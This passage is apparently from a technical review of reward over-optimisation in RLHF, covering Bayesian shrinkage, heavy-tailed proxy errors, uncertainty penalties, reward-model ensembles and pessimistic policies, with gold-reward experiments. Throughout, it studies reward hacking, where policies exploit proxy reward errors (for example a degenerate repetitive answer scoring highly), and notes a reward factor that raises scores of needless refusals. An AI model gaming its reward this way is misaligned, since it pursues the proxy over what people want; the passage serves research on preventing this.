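The guarantee for posterior means still holds within the model. If true reward increased in proportion to length, 9.9 would be a fair forecast for the third response, however it was chosen. The error comes from assuming that reward is linear in length, and a prior on the slope cannot correct that assumption.

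A different prior could pull the ten-unit response back towards the average. Gaussian process models usually assume that rewards are correlated for similar responses and nearly independent for very different ones. Suppose the closest well-measured response has a reward of 3. If the prior correlation between it and a new response is 0.9, the new response has a posterior mean of 2.7. If the correlation is 0.1, the posterior mean is 0.3. The effect depends on how the model measures similarity. If it uses the reward network's own features, a strange response that happens to have the features of a good one will still get a high reward.

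### Heavy-tailed errors

The weight formula also assumes normal errors. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the initial policy and without improving its average gold reward. The policy usually responds as the initial policy would, but with probability c/t it produces a response that scores above t, which adds about c to the average proxy reward. As t grows, the KL penalty for this change approaches zero.

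Kwa and colleagues do not discuss shrinkage, but their argument implies that linear shrinkage, which multiplies every score by the same weight, offers no defence. Multiplying a heavy-tailed score by 0.5 leaves it heavy-tailed, so the same strategy works with a larger t.

With the right error distribution, however, the posterior mean from a Bayesian fit can rank a response with a lower estimate above one with a higher estimate. Suppose true rewards are normal with variance 1 and the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. An estimate of 2 then implies a true reward of about 0.72 on average, while an estimate of 10 implies only about 0.20, because a score that extreme is almost certainly an error. To benefit from this, a developer would have to know in advance that the errors were heavy-tailed.

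The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 sequences from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were close to normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed much more exploitable ones. Light-tailed scores also do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, although heavy-tailed errors would be unusual in that case.

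Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty eventually makes the gold reward arbitrarily high. Gao and colleagues observed a decline instead, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the response. In one of their examples, scores are exact for very good and very bad responses, but noisy for those with true rewards between −1 and 1. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, but nearly all of the most extreme scores belong to mediocre responses, so stronger selection on the score yields them. Here too the noise is unequal, and a posterior mean could correct for it only if the model allowed the noise to vary with quality.

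### A limit for every estimator

However good the fit, a finite set of comparisons can support only so much improvement. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit from a simple model. There is a large collection of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given response is a suitable answer to a new prompt with probability p, independently of its reward, so p roughly measures how useful comparisons from one prompt are for another. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the expected gain over a starting policy that ignores rewards is at most

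σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K comes from how far the policy moves. If rewards are normal, moving a distance K from the starting policy can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge. The data also limit the gain, which gives the part with M. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the new prompt. Every other response has a posterior mean equal to the overall average, so the policy can do no better than the best of those 2pM, which is on average at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the mean.

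If p is 0.01, the limit from the data is 3.26σ with 10,000 comparisons, and any KL budget beyond 5.3 is useless. A million comparisons raise the limit to only 4.45σ. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some policies achieve a gain within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when the budget and the effective amount of data are both large. These policies compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses and use the posterior mean as the proxy.

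Their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model tested how fast the peak gold reward grows with M. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses on each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fit in √(log M) for this proxy dropped to around 95%, slightly worse than the fit in log M. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √(log M).

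The experiments support the slow growth better than they support the theoretical model behind it. Each response appeared in only one pair. In the model, every winner of a noiseless pair has the same posterior mean, 0.56σ above average, so no policy could gain more than that however many pairs there were. The test responses appeared in no pair, so the model, read literally, predicts no gain. The proxies improved because their networks generalised from one response to another, which the model represents only through p. Since a and b were fitted, the experiments also don't test the height of the limit.

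Shrinkage cannot raise the limit, which applies to every estimator. But the gold reward need not fall once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM). If the policy maximised a correct posterior mean, the gold reward would level off there, so any decline must come from a proxy that differs from the posterior mean. Shrinkage can also bring the gold reward closer to the limit before that point. For a small KL budget, the gain is about ρσ√(2K), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the gold reward across responses. Shrinking every estimate by the same factor leaves ρ unchanged. In the earlier example with half the responses poorly measured, ρ is 0.42 for the raw estimates and 0.71 for the posterior means, so the posterior means would give about two-thirds more gain at the same small K. Aouad and colleagues trained all their proxies with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and slight weight decay, so their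 results do not show how much of this improvement a Bayesian fit would achieve in a real reward model.

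## Theory: penalising a reward for its uncertainty

A policy that maximises expected reward uses only the posterior mean and, as the previous section explained, no other policy does better on average if the model is right. Lowering a reward for its variance is therefore a further choice, which doesn't follow from Bayes' rule and can reduce the average reward. A developer might still make that choice to avoid very bad outcomes or because they doubt the model.

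### One variance, two signs

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives two adjusted rewards from the same posterior, one above the mean and one below it.

The optimistic derivation treats the choice of a policy as an inference problem. Suppose a response with reward r counts as a success with probability exp(r/β), after shifting all rewards so that the largest possible one is zero. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of responses among the successes. When r is known, this is exactly the optimal policy from the first section. When r is uncertain, the policy is the one that would be optimal for the reward

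β · log(average of exp(r/β)).

The exponential gives pleasant surprises more weight than unpleasant ones, so uncertainty raises the result. For a normal posterior with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ + σ²/(2β). (A normal distribution has no largest value, so the success probability is only a loose interpretation here, as Hahami and colleagues acknowledge.)

The pessimistic derivation imagines an adversary who can replace the posterior with a worse distribution of rewards, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. With a normal posterior, lowering the mean by δ costs βδ²/(2σ²). The adversary does best with δ = σ²/β, which lowers the reward by σ²/β at a cost of σ²/(2β). The net result is μ − σ²/(2β). For any posterior, the formula is

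−β · log(average of exp(−r/β)).

Suppose β = 1, response A has mean 2 and variance 4, and response B has mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. If the starting policy produces the two equally often, the optimal policies are:

| | Posterior mean | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Reward of B | 1.5 | 1.625 | 1.375 |
| Odds of A against B | 1.6 to 1 | 10.8 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

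The posterior alone does not justify either a bonus or a penalty for uncertainty. The optimistic rule, which Hahami and colleagues describe as Bayesian, also depends on the invented success probability, and the pessimistic rule depends on the invented adversary.

In both formulas, the KL coefficient β sets the size of the adjustment. In the example, the pessimistic rule ranks A higher when β is above 3.75 and B higher when it is below. Since a small β amplifies errors in the reward, it makes some sense for the penalty to grow as β shrinks. But β then controls both how far the policy can move and how cautious it is about uncertain rewards. Hahami and colleagues tie the two together for simplicity and note that a developer could set them separately.

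### Rules for ensembles

Developers who train several reward models have to combine their scores somehow. They commonly use the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that all three are versions of the pessimistic formula. For K models with scores r_1 to r_K, it becomes

−β · log((1/K) · Σ exp(−r_i/β)).

As β grows, this approaches the mean, and as β approaches zero, it approaches the minimum because the lowest score dominates the sum. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

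The last version can fail badly when the scores are not normally distributed. Hahami and colleagues give the example of ten models, of which eight score a suspect response highly and two flag it as bad. If the eight give it 2 and the two give it −2, the mean is 1.2, the minimum is −2 and the estimated variance is 2.84.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
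| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any model in the ensemble. The rule also applies the same penalty to a response that two models score very low as to one that two models score very high, since both have the same variance.

Small ensembles estimate the variance poorly. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of the estimate is √(2/(K − 1)) times the true variance. With five models that is 71%, and reducing it to 10% would take 201 models. In the earlier example, suppose an ensemble of five estimates both means and B's variance exactly, so that only its estimate of A's variance, which is 4, can be wrong. About 13% of the time that estimate is below 1.25, and A then beats B under the pessimistic rule. A policy that searches through many responses will tend to find those whose variance the ensemble underestimated,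 so the optimiser's curse also affects the penalty.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score when β is small. A Bayesian final layer avoids the sampling error of a small ensemble by calculating the variance from a formula, although the result still depends on the prior and the features. With either method, a variance that is four times too small makes the penalty four times too small. Developers often tune the coefficient on the variance instead of fixing it at 1/(2β), which may correct such errors without anyone noticing them.

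### A guarantee for pessimistic policies

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward can fail where a policy trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The example has one prompt and four possible responses. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the two weights that matter are −1 and 0.1.

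| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| a2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| a3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The dataset compares a1 with a2 many times, which measures the second weight precisely. It compares a2 with a3 only once, and nothing else in the data bears on the first weight. Although a2 is the worse of that pair, it wins 27% of the time. When it does, the maximum-likelihood fit makes the first weight positive, and the policy picks a1 or a2, each at least one point worse than a4. More comparisons of a1 with a2 don't help, so the expected loss stays at about 0.27 or more. (The published proof settles for a bound of 0.1.)

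Shrinkage does not prevent this mistake. With a standard normal prior, the posterior mean of the first weight after a2's lucky win is 0.41, which is still positive, so a1 still ranks first. This is consistent with the previous section, where choosing by the posterior mean was best on average over rewards drawn from the prior. Under this prior the first weight is as likely to be positive as negative, so relying on the only available result is a reasonable bet. Zhu and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, including those where the bet fails.

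The pessimistic method finds a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability, and scores each policy by its lowest average reward within that set. If the set contains the true weights, always choosing a1 scores no higher than its true reward of −0.9. The reward for a4 depends only on the well-measured second weight, so its score approaches 0.1 as comparisons accumulate, and the policy chooses it.

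In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

c · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons. The number c measures coverage. It is large if the comparisons reveal little about how the best policy's responses differ, on average, from some chosen reference. The data needn't cover other responses well. In the example, poor coverage of a1 and a2 does no harm, because the best policy never produces them. Had a1 been the best response, the pessimistic policy could have missed it. The same bound holds against any other policy, so pessimism at least competes with the best policy that the data cover well.

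Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in fixed, known features. For nonlinear rewards, their bound on the estimation error includes a term that does not vanish with more data. They note that the method may not be directly usable with a neural network. They see the ordinary KL penalty as a practical substitute, although it does not account for coverage.

The linear assumption matters most for responses far from the data. In the previous section's example of length, the posterior mean of the weight was 0.99 and its variance 0.0099. Subtracting variance/(2β) from the reward gives

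0.99·L − 0.00495·L²/β

for a response of length L, which peaks at L = 100β. The variance penalty thus puts a limit on length, although with β = 1 that limit is so high that a response of ten units still scores 9.4. Zhu and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which grows only in proportion to length. In this example, such a penalty would not stop the reward from rising with length unless it subtracted about ten standard deviations.

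### Pessimism in direct preference optimisation

Direct methods have no separate reward to penalise. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) divides the preference pairs into several non-overlapping sets and trains a policy on each. It then combines the policies, roughly by giving each response the lowest probability that any policy assigns it and rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. A response remains likely only if every policy makes it likely.

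The guarantee for the combined policy depends on how often the data contain the responses that a good policy would give. For one prompt, the coverage number of a policy π is the sum over responses of π(y)²/π_data(y), where π_data(y) is how often y appears in the data. Suppose the best response makes up half of the data and a bad one makes up a thousandth. A policy that always gives the best response has a coverage number of 2, and one that always gives the bad response has a coverage number of 1,000. Guarantees for ordinary direct preference optimisation depend on the largest coverage number of any policy, which is at least 1,000 in this example. The guarantee for the combined policy depends only on the coverage number of the policy one wants to match, which is 2 if that policy always gives the best response. With everything else in the bounds equal, the ordinary method would need at least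 500 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

The proof treats every prompt and response as a separate item, with no generalisation between them. The bound on the number of comparisons grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible responses. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each, that factor is a billion, so the theorem can't explain success on real language tasks. Earlier pessimistic methods allow more general policies, but they require the distribution that generated the responses to be known. Barla and colleagues describe allowing such policies without this requirement as an open problem.

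Adding policies to the ensemble makes it less likely that all of them overrate a response, but each learns from less data. If each policy had an even chance of underrating a response, all the members of an ensemble of three would overrate it one time in eight. For the thousand prompts above, a guarantee with 95% confidence requires more than 80 policies. In practice, Barla and colleagues found that two or three were enough to prevent the decline they saw with the ordinary method.

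### Scarce data and disagreement

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes subtracting a penalty λ·s(x, y) from the reward, where s can be any measure of uncertainty or sensitivity. Two common candidates for the variance are uncertainty caused by scarce data and disagreement between raters.

Suppose 1,000 raters compare response C with a reference whose reward is zero. Half of them give C a reward of 3 and half give it −3, so about half choose it. A pooled fit estimates a reward close to zero, with a variance of about 0.004. Ten times as many raters would reduce this variance to 0.0004, but the variance between the raters' own rewards would stay at 9. Response D has been compared with the reference only once. With a standard normal prior, the variance of its estimated reward is 0.83, and nobody knows how much raters disagree about it.

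With β = 1, a penalty for scarce data lowers D's reward by 0.41 and barely changes C's, while a penalty for disagreement lowers C's by 4.5. C's estimate is already an accurate average across raters, so it needs no penalty if the aim is to maximise that average. Penalising C makes sense if the aim is to avoid responses that many people strongly dislike, regardless of how many labels there are. Over-optimisation comes partly from errors in rewards that few comparisons support, so the variance from scarce data is more relevant to it.

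Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines both kinds of uncertainty in a single weight on the reward. This weight can lower the scores of both C and D, but the developer can't tell from it whether more labels would help. *RewardUQ* describes another approach, which treats a small gap between two scores as a sign of uncertainty. The gap measures something different, because two responses can be equally good beyond reasonable doubt.

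### Variance relative to a reference

Because baselines cancel in preference pairs, the variance of a single score can be misleading. Suppose three reward models score responses A and B to the same prompt:

| Reward model | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −9.5 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Variance | 110.25 | 100 | 0.25 |

All three prefer A, but their baselines differ, which causes most of the wide variation in their scores. With β = 1, penalising the variance of each score gives A about −54 and B −50, so B wins. If B is the reference, B scores 0 and A scores 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, so A wins.

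Developers can reduce the problem by centring each model's scores, a step that *RewardUQ* says they often overlook. Centring may not be enough for a Bayesian final layer. The version tested in *RewardUQ* correctly learns from the differences between the features of paired responses, but calculates each response's uncertainty from that response's features alone. If a feature never differs between paired responses, the prior alone determines its contribution to that uncertainty.

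Zhu and colleagues instead subtract a reference set of features before calculating the penalty, and suggest using the most common features in the data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also subtracts a reference, but measures uncertainty by how much features vary among the starting policy's responses. This measures how unusual a response is for that policy, which can differ from how much information the preference pairs provide about the response's reward.

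*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) also uses a reference answer, such as a good human-written one or one from the starting policy. But it measures coverage using the features of each training response separately, not the differences within pairs. If both responses in every pair were polite, politeness would count as well covered, even though the comparisons would provide no information about its value.

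### The cost of pessimism

Pessimism lowers the scores of unusual responses, good or bad. In the first example, A has about a 60% chance of being better than B, but the pessimistic policy favours B by four to one. Whether the protection outweighs this drawback depends on how the errors are related across prompts.

Suppose that on each of 10,000 prompts a policy can give a familiar response with a known reward of 1.2 or an unusual one whose reward has posterior mean 1.5 and variance 1. With β = 1, the unusual response has a pessimistic score of 1.0, so a policy that picks the higher score always gives the familiar one and loses an average of 0.3 per prompt. If the errors are independent, they nearly cancel over 10,000 prompts. The average reward of the unusual responses then has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the caution achieves almost nothing. But if all the unusual responses are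 in verse, and the uncertainty comes from a single poorly known weight on verse, their average reward has a standard deviation of 1. The unusual responses then have a 38% chance of being worse on average than the familiar ones, and caution is easier to justify.

Penalising each response separately treats these two cases alike. Zhang and colleagues instead look for the reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole, among those the data allow. They prove that this is less conservative than penalising each response. Suppose one response has reward 1 + w and another 1 − w, where w is unknown but between −1 and 1. Either response could have a reward as low as 0, but a policy that gives both equally often has an average reward of 1 whatever w is.

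One proposed method uses reference responses to limit pessimism, on the grounds that too much of it can prevent training from finding a good policy. The method compares the policy's reward with that of the references under the same worst-case reward function. A policy that matches the references scores zero under every reward function, so uncertainty about the reward cannot lower its score. This keeps the policy from becoming much more conservative than the references, but makes the result depend on their quality.

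With a fixed dataset, a pessimistic policy may avoid a good response indefinitely, because nobody collects the labels that would show its value. For collecting new data, Zhu and colleagues suggest the opposite approach of asking raters about the pairs whose feature differences the existing comparisons cover least. In the first example, about fifteen evenly matched comparisons with a response of known reward would reduce A's variance from 4 to 0.25. If A's mean stayed at 2, its pessimistic score would rise from 0 to 1.875, and A would overtake B.

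## Experiments that optimise against a known gold reward

Theory can't determine whether pessimism does more good than harm for a real reward model, because that depends on where the model's errors fall. The gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues allows a direct test, and several teams have repeated it with reward models that include some form of uncertainty. It matters whether each team changed the variance penalty or the prior, because a penalty can help even if the estimated reward stays the same, and a prior can help without any penalty.

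### A penalty around an unchanged estimate

In 2024, *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* tested an uncertainty penalty on its own. The proxy was an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built from a language model with 70 million parameters. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. After training the proxy, the researchers placed a Laplace approximation around its adapter weights, which gave each response's score a variance, Λ, without changing the score itself. They then ranked responses by the score minus either kΛ or k√Λ, for several values of k. Any gain came from the penalty, because the underlying scores were the same.

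The team drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They used the same samples to estimate the gold score for smaller n, weighting each response by the chance that it would be the best of n chosen at random. (With three responses and n = 2, the top one is best in two of the three possible pairs, and the middle one is best in the third.) Under the ordinary proxy, the gold score rose and then fell at large n. The penalty improved the gold score considerably. It also grew with n, as expected if larger samples contain more responses unlike the training data. Penalties based on variance and standard deviation worked about equally well.

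Averaging several ordinary proxies also did much better than using one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the average improved results further. The combined formula treats the proxies' errors as independent, so with five proxies of equal variance it penalises only a fifth of that variance. It also leaves out disagreement between the proxies.

According to the paper's conclusion, the method also gave the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but the paper only presents best-of-n results for the method. Its one reinforcement learning curve shows over-optimisation without the method. The gold reward collapsed after a few thousand steps against a learned proxy. One answer ended by repeating "quality and quality", and the proxy scored it 7.1 while the gold model scored it −0.9.

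### Averages and penalties in ensembles

The set-up for that experiment came from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), in which Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. They then compared optimising against the mean of the five scores with two pessimistic alternatives, the minimum score and the mean minus λ times the variance. In half of the experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

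Suppose all five proxies give a familiar response 1.5, while one of them badly overrates an unusual response:

| | Familiar response | Unusual response |
|---|---|---|
| The five scores | 1.5 each | 8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2 |
| Minimum | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.5 | −2.5 |

Averaging acts like shrinkage here. It reduces the unusual response's score from 8 to 2 and leaves the familiar response's score unchanged, because the proxies' scores for it agree. The unusual response still scores higher after averaging, and only the two pessimistic rules choose the familiar one.

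The best-of-n results are consistent with this. With clean labels, none of the three rules led to over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, and all of them achieved gold rewards up to about 30% above the average single proxy. With some labels reversed, the gain reached about 75%, but the gold reward eventually declined under the mean, though not under the two pessimistic rules. The zero point of a gold reward is a convention, so the shapes of the curves are more informative than the percentages. Averaging was therefore enough unless the labels were noisy, in which case a penalty was useful.

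All five proxies were trained on the same reversed labels, but their scores differed from each other much more than with clean labels, so the reversals must have affected each proxy differently. If the proxies had all made the same mistakes, their scores would have agreed and the penalty would have been useless.

Coste and colleagues also measured this variance during PPO training. When PPO maximised the mean, the variance grew about threefold with clean labels and 2.5-fold with reversed ones. When it maximised the mean minus 0.1 times the variance, the variance grew by only about 20% with reversed labels. Without the variance penalty, the policy seems to drift towards responses the proxies disagree about, as the optimiser's curse predicts.

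Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO than with best-of-n. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced it but did not stop it. A KL coefficient of 0.01 prevented it under either rule, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single proxy trained on the reversed labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold reward.

These comparisons favour each method somewhat, because Coste and colleagues used the gold reward to choose the KL coefficient and reported the best-performing λ for best-of-n. A developer with only human labels would find this harder. The choice of λ seems to matter little, since most reasonable values worked, and the minimum has no coefficient to set. The benefit also persisted with more training data and with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, almost as large as the policy.

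Training five reward models takes a lot of compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tried a single network with three scoring layers. The proxy and policy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. With ordinary PPO, gold reward rose and then fell as usual, and the three-headed proxy did better. The paper limits its ensembles to three members on the grounds that earlier work found no benefit from more, although Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable improvement from three to four. According to *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, another earlier study found that ensembles of final layers helped best-of-n only a little. Scoring layers trained on the same fixed features tend to give similar scores, so the results may depend on how much of the rest of the network is trained with them.

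### A prior that changes the estimate

None of these methods puts a new prior on the reward. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, do, and they subtract nothing for uncertainty. An ordinary reward model multiplies the network's features by weights of either sign. Theirs gives each response y a set of 1,024 activations θ_k, none of them negative, and computes

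r(x, y) = Σ θ_k · Φ_k,

where the weights Φ_k are also non-negative and are the same for all responses. The prior on every activation and weight is a Gamma distribution with both settings equal to 1. Its density is highest at zero, so it favours rewards built from a few active factors. The team uses variational inference, with the network outputting the parameters of an approximate posterior for the activations. Training minimises

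Bradley-Terry loss + η · (KL_θ + KL_Φ),

where the two KL terms measure how far the approximate posteriors have moved from their priors.

Duan and colleagues call this a hierarchical Bayesian extension of the Bradley-Terry model. Its levels are the features of one response and the weights that all responses share, so it doesn't pool across raters or prompts. The team also fixes the parameters of the Gamma distribution instead of estimating them.

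Because no weight can be negative, an active factor cannot lower a reward. One of the twenty largest weights belongs to a factor that activates most strongly when a model answers "How do I blow up a balloon?" with "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." GPT-5, which the team used to interpret the factors, described this one as mishandled safety and poor answers. The factor therefore raises the reward of a needless refusal, which can score below a better answer only if it activates other factors less.

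In the best-of-n test, the team sampled up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from two small Gemma models. With the newer model, the responses chosen by the ordinary Bradley-Terry proxy had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores, and their gold scores fell as n grew. The gold scores of the non-negative model's choices held up. This supports the idea that changing the estimate can curb over-optimisation without a penalty. However, 405 samples correspond to a KL divergence of only 5, compared with 8.4 in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. The gold model's name also suggests that it was trained on Unified-Feedback, as the proxies were. If so, the test would not detect any bias that both acquired from that dataset.

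**Scarce and noisy labels.** On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the non-negative model trained on 1,000 pairs matched an ordinary model trained on 20,000. With 40% of its training labels reversed, it did about as well as an ordinary model with 10% to 20% reversed. These tests measure how often a model picks the better of two given responses, and involve no optimisation against the reward model.

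If the gain came mainly from reducing sampling error, it should fade as data accumulate, as it did over a baseball season. With the older Gemma model, the percentages of correct choices were:

| Test set | Ordinary, 40,000 pairs | Non-negative, 40,000 pairs | Ordinary, 400,000 pairs | Non-negative, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 74.2 | 72.1 | 77.0 |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3 | 83.6 | 73.4 | 86.4 |
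| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 75.2 | 71.2 | 76.1 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 73.2 |

With ten times as much data, the gain fell only from 5.4 points to 4.9 on Unified-Feedback and from 13.3 to 13.0 on HHH Alignment, but it fell from 8.0 to 5.0 on RewardBench. Something other than sampling error therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement.

The prior's strength doesn't seem to explain it either. In a standard variational fit with the loss averaged over pairs, the prior on each response's activations would have a weight of 1, and the prior on the shared weights would have a weight of one divided by the number of pairs, or 0.000025 for 40,000 pairs. Duan and colleagues set η to 0.00001 for both, so the prior on the activations has very little influence. When they reduced η by another factor of ten, the RewardBench score was still 72.7.

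The architecture or the learning rate could be responsible. The learning rate was five times higher for the non-negative model than for the ordinary one. The experiments don't separate these causes. An ordinary model with the same layers and learning rate but no prior would have been a useful comparison.

Most of the non-negative model's advantage under label noise also disappears when it is compared with GRM, a stronger baseline. GRM has no prior of this kind and instead trains the network to keep generating text while it learns to score. With 40,000 pairs and 25% of labels reversed, the accuracies on Unified-Feedback for the older Gemma model were 66.0% for the ordinary model, 71.1% for GRM and 71.8% for the non-negative model. For the newer Gemma model, they were 71.2%, 75.1% and 74.6%, respectively.

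On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, Duan and colleagues found that the correlation between a response's length and its score fell from 0.488 with the ordinary model to 0.123 with theirs. Shrinkage alone would not produce such a large drop if the data had already determined the weight on length well. Accuracy on the same pairs rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

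The team also used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama models against a non-negative reward model, and tested them on eight benchmarks. The starting models' individual scores average 67.5 and 62.1, but the paper gives these averages as 62.83 and 55.68. The averages after training, 74.98 and 62.25, are correct, so the gains are about 7.5 and 0.2 points rather than the reported 12.15 and 6.57.

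Nearly all of the first gain comes from two reading and trivia benchmarks. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 33% to 72%, probably because the model changed how it formats its answers, since PPO on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to teach that many facts. For the second Llama model, four of the five rival reward models produced higher averages. Benchmark accuracy is also an indirect measure, because a policy can become more accurate while people like its answers less.

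Two experts also compared 50 pairs of answers from the first Llama model before and after training. One preferred the trained model's answer 26 times and the original's 21 times, while the other preferred the trained model's 25 times and the original's 10 times. Because the comparison was with the untrained policy, it doesn't show whether an ordinary reward model would have done as well.

### A prior on the preference probability

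Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the prior on the probability that one response beats another. Their reward model takes N example comparisons along with the prompt, so users can change its criteria without retraining. It gives each response a utility and a confidence. For a pair of responses, the difference in utility sets the mean of a Beta distribution, and the two confidences set how narrow it is. Training pulls this distribution, with weight λ/N, towards a uniform prior.

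They prove that the best fitted probability for the winner of a training pair is

(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With N = λ = 1, the probability is two-thirds, as if each response had also won one imaginary comparison. This gives a reward gap of 0.69, almost the same as the 0.675 that a standard normal prior gave after one comparison. With the preferred λ of 0.1, the probability is 92% for one example and 98.8% for eight.

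Hong and colleagues describe this as a theoretical guarantee against over-optimisation. The theorem guarantees only a finite reward gap on each training pair. The limit on that gap is the same whether the preferred response won clearly or by luck, and the theorem doesn't cover responses outside the data, where most of the harmful errors occur.

Their ablation gives clearer evidence that shrinkage improved calibration, because the versions share the same network, data and examples. The researchers reversed the preference in some of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. With 16 examples, the average mismatch was 0.27 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, 0.25 for the Beta version without shrinkage towards the prior, and 0.13 or 0.14 with shrinkage.

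They also tested reinforcement learning in mathematics, where the gold standard is whether the final answer is correct. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with several rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 37.2% |
| Exact check of the answer | 50.4% |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry model | 51.4% |
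| Beta model, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |
| Beta model, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |

The best Beta model beat the ordinary one by 12 problems, which could be chance. The two models also started from different language models, and a stronger pull towards the prior gave worse results. The accuracies after training are the highest each policy reached, so they would not show a later decline.

The reward in these runs was the utility multiplied by a function of the confidence. This moves uncertain scores towards zero, lowering positive scores and raising negative ones. The training loss depends only on differences in utility, so the position of zero is arbitrary. Whether uncertainty raises or lowers a response's score is therefore arbitrary too.

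### Comparing measures of uncertainty

Each of these teams estimated uncertainty in one way. *RewardUQ* compared four methods under the same conditions: an ensemble of small scoring networks, an ensemble of adapters, a method that randomly switches off parts of one network, and a Bayesian final layer. The researchers trained each on three preference datasets, using language models of up to 32 billion parameters for the methods that needed less compute, and tested them on RewardBench. They called a prediction confident if the intervals around the two rewards did not overlap. Their ranking score rose with confident correct predictions and fell with confident wrong ones.

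The Bayesian final layer came first in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian layer and the small networks both rely on fixed features, and they did much better when the starting model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than the methods that train the whole network. Most earlier work used general-purpose models, so it may have underestimated the fixed-feature methods.

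The Bayesian layer tested here was also a rough approximation. Each comparison should add information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, where p is the predicted probability of the result. To save computation, *RewardUQ* gives every comparison a weight of 1, which makes the variance at least four times too small wherever the data outweigh the prior. A tuned multiplier can correct the overall size of the variance, but not the relative sizes for different responses, which a penalty depends on.

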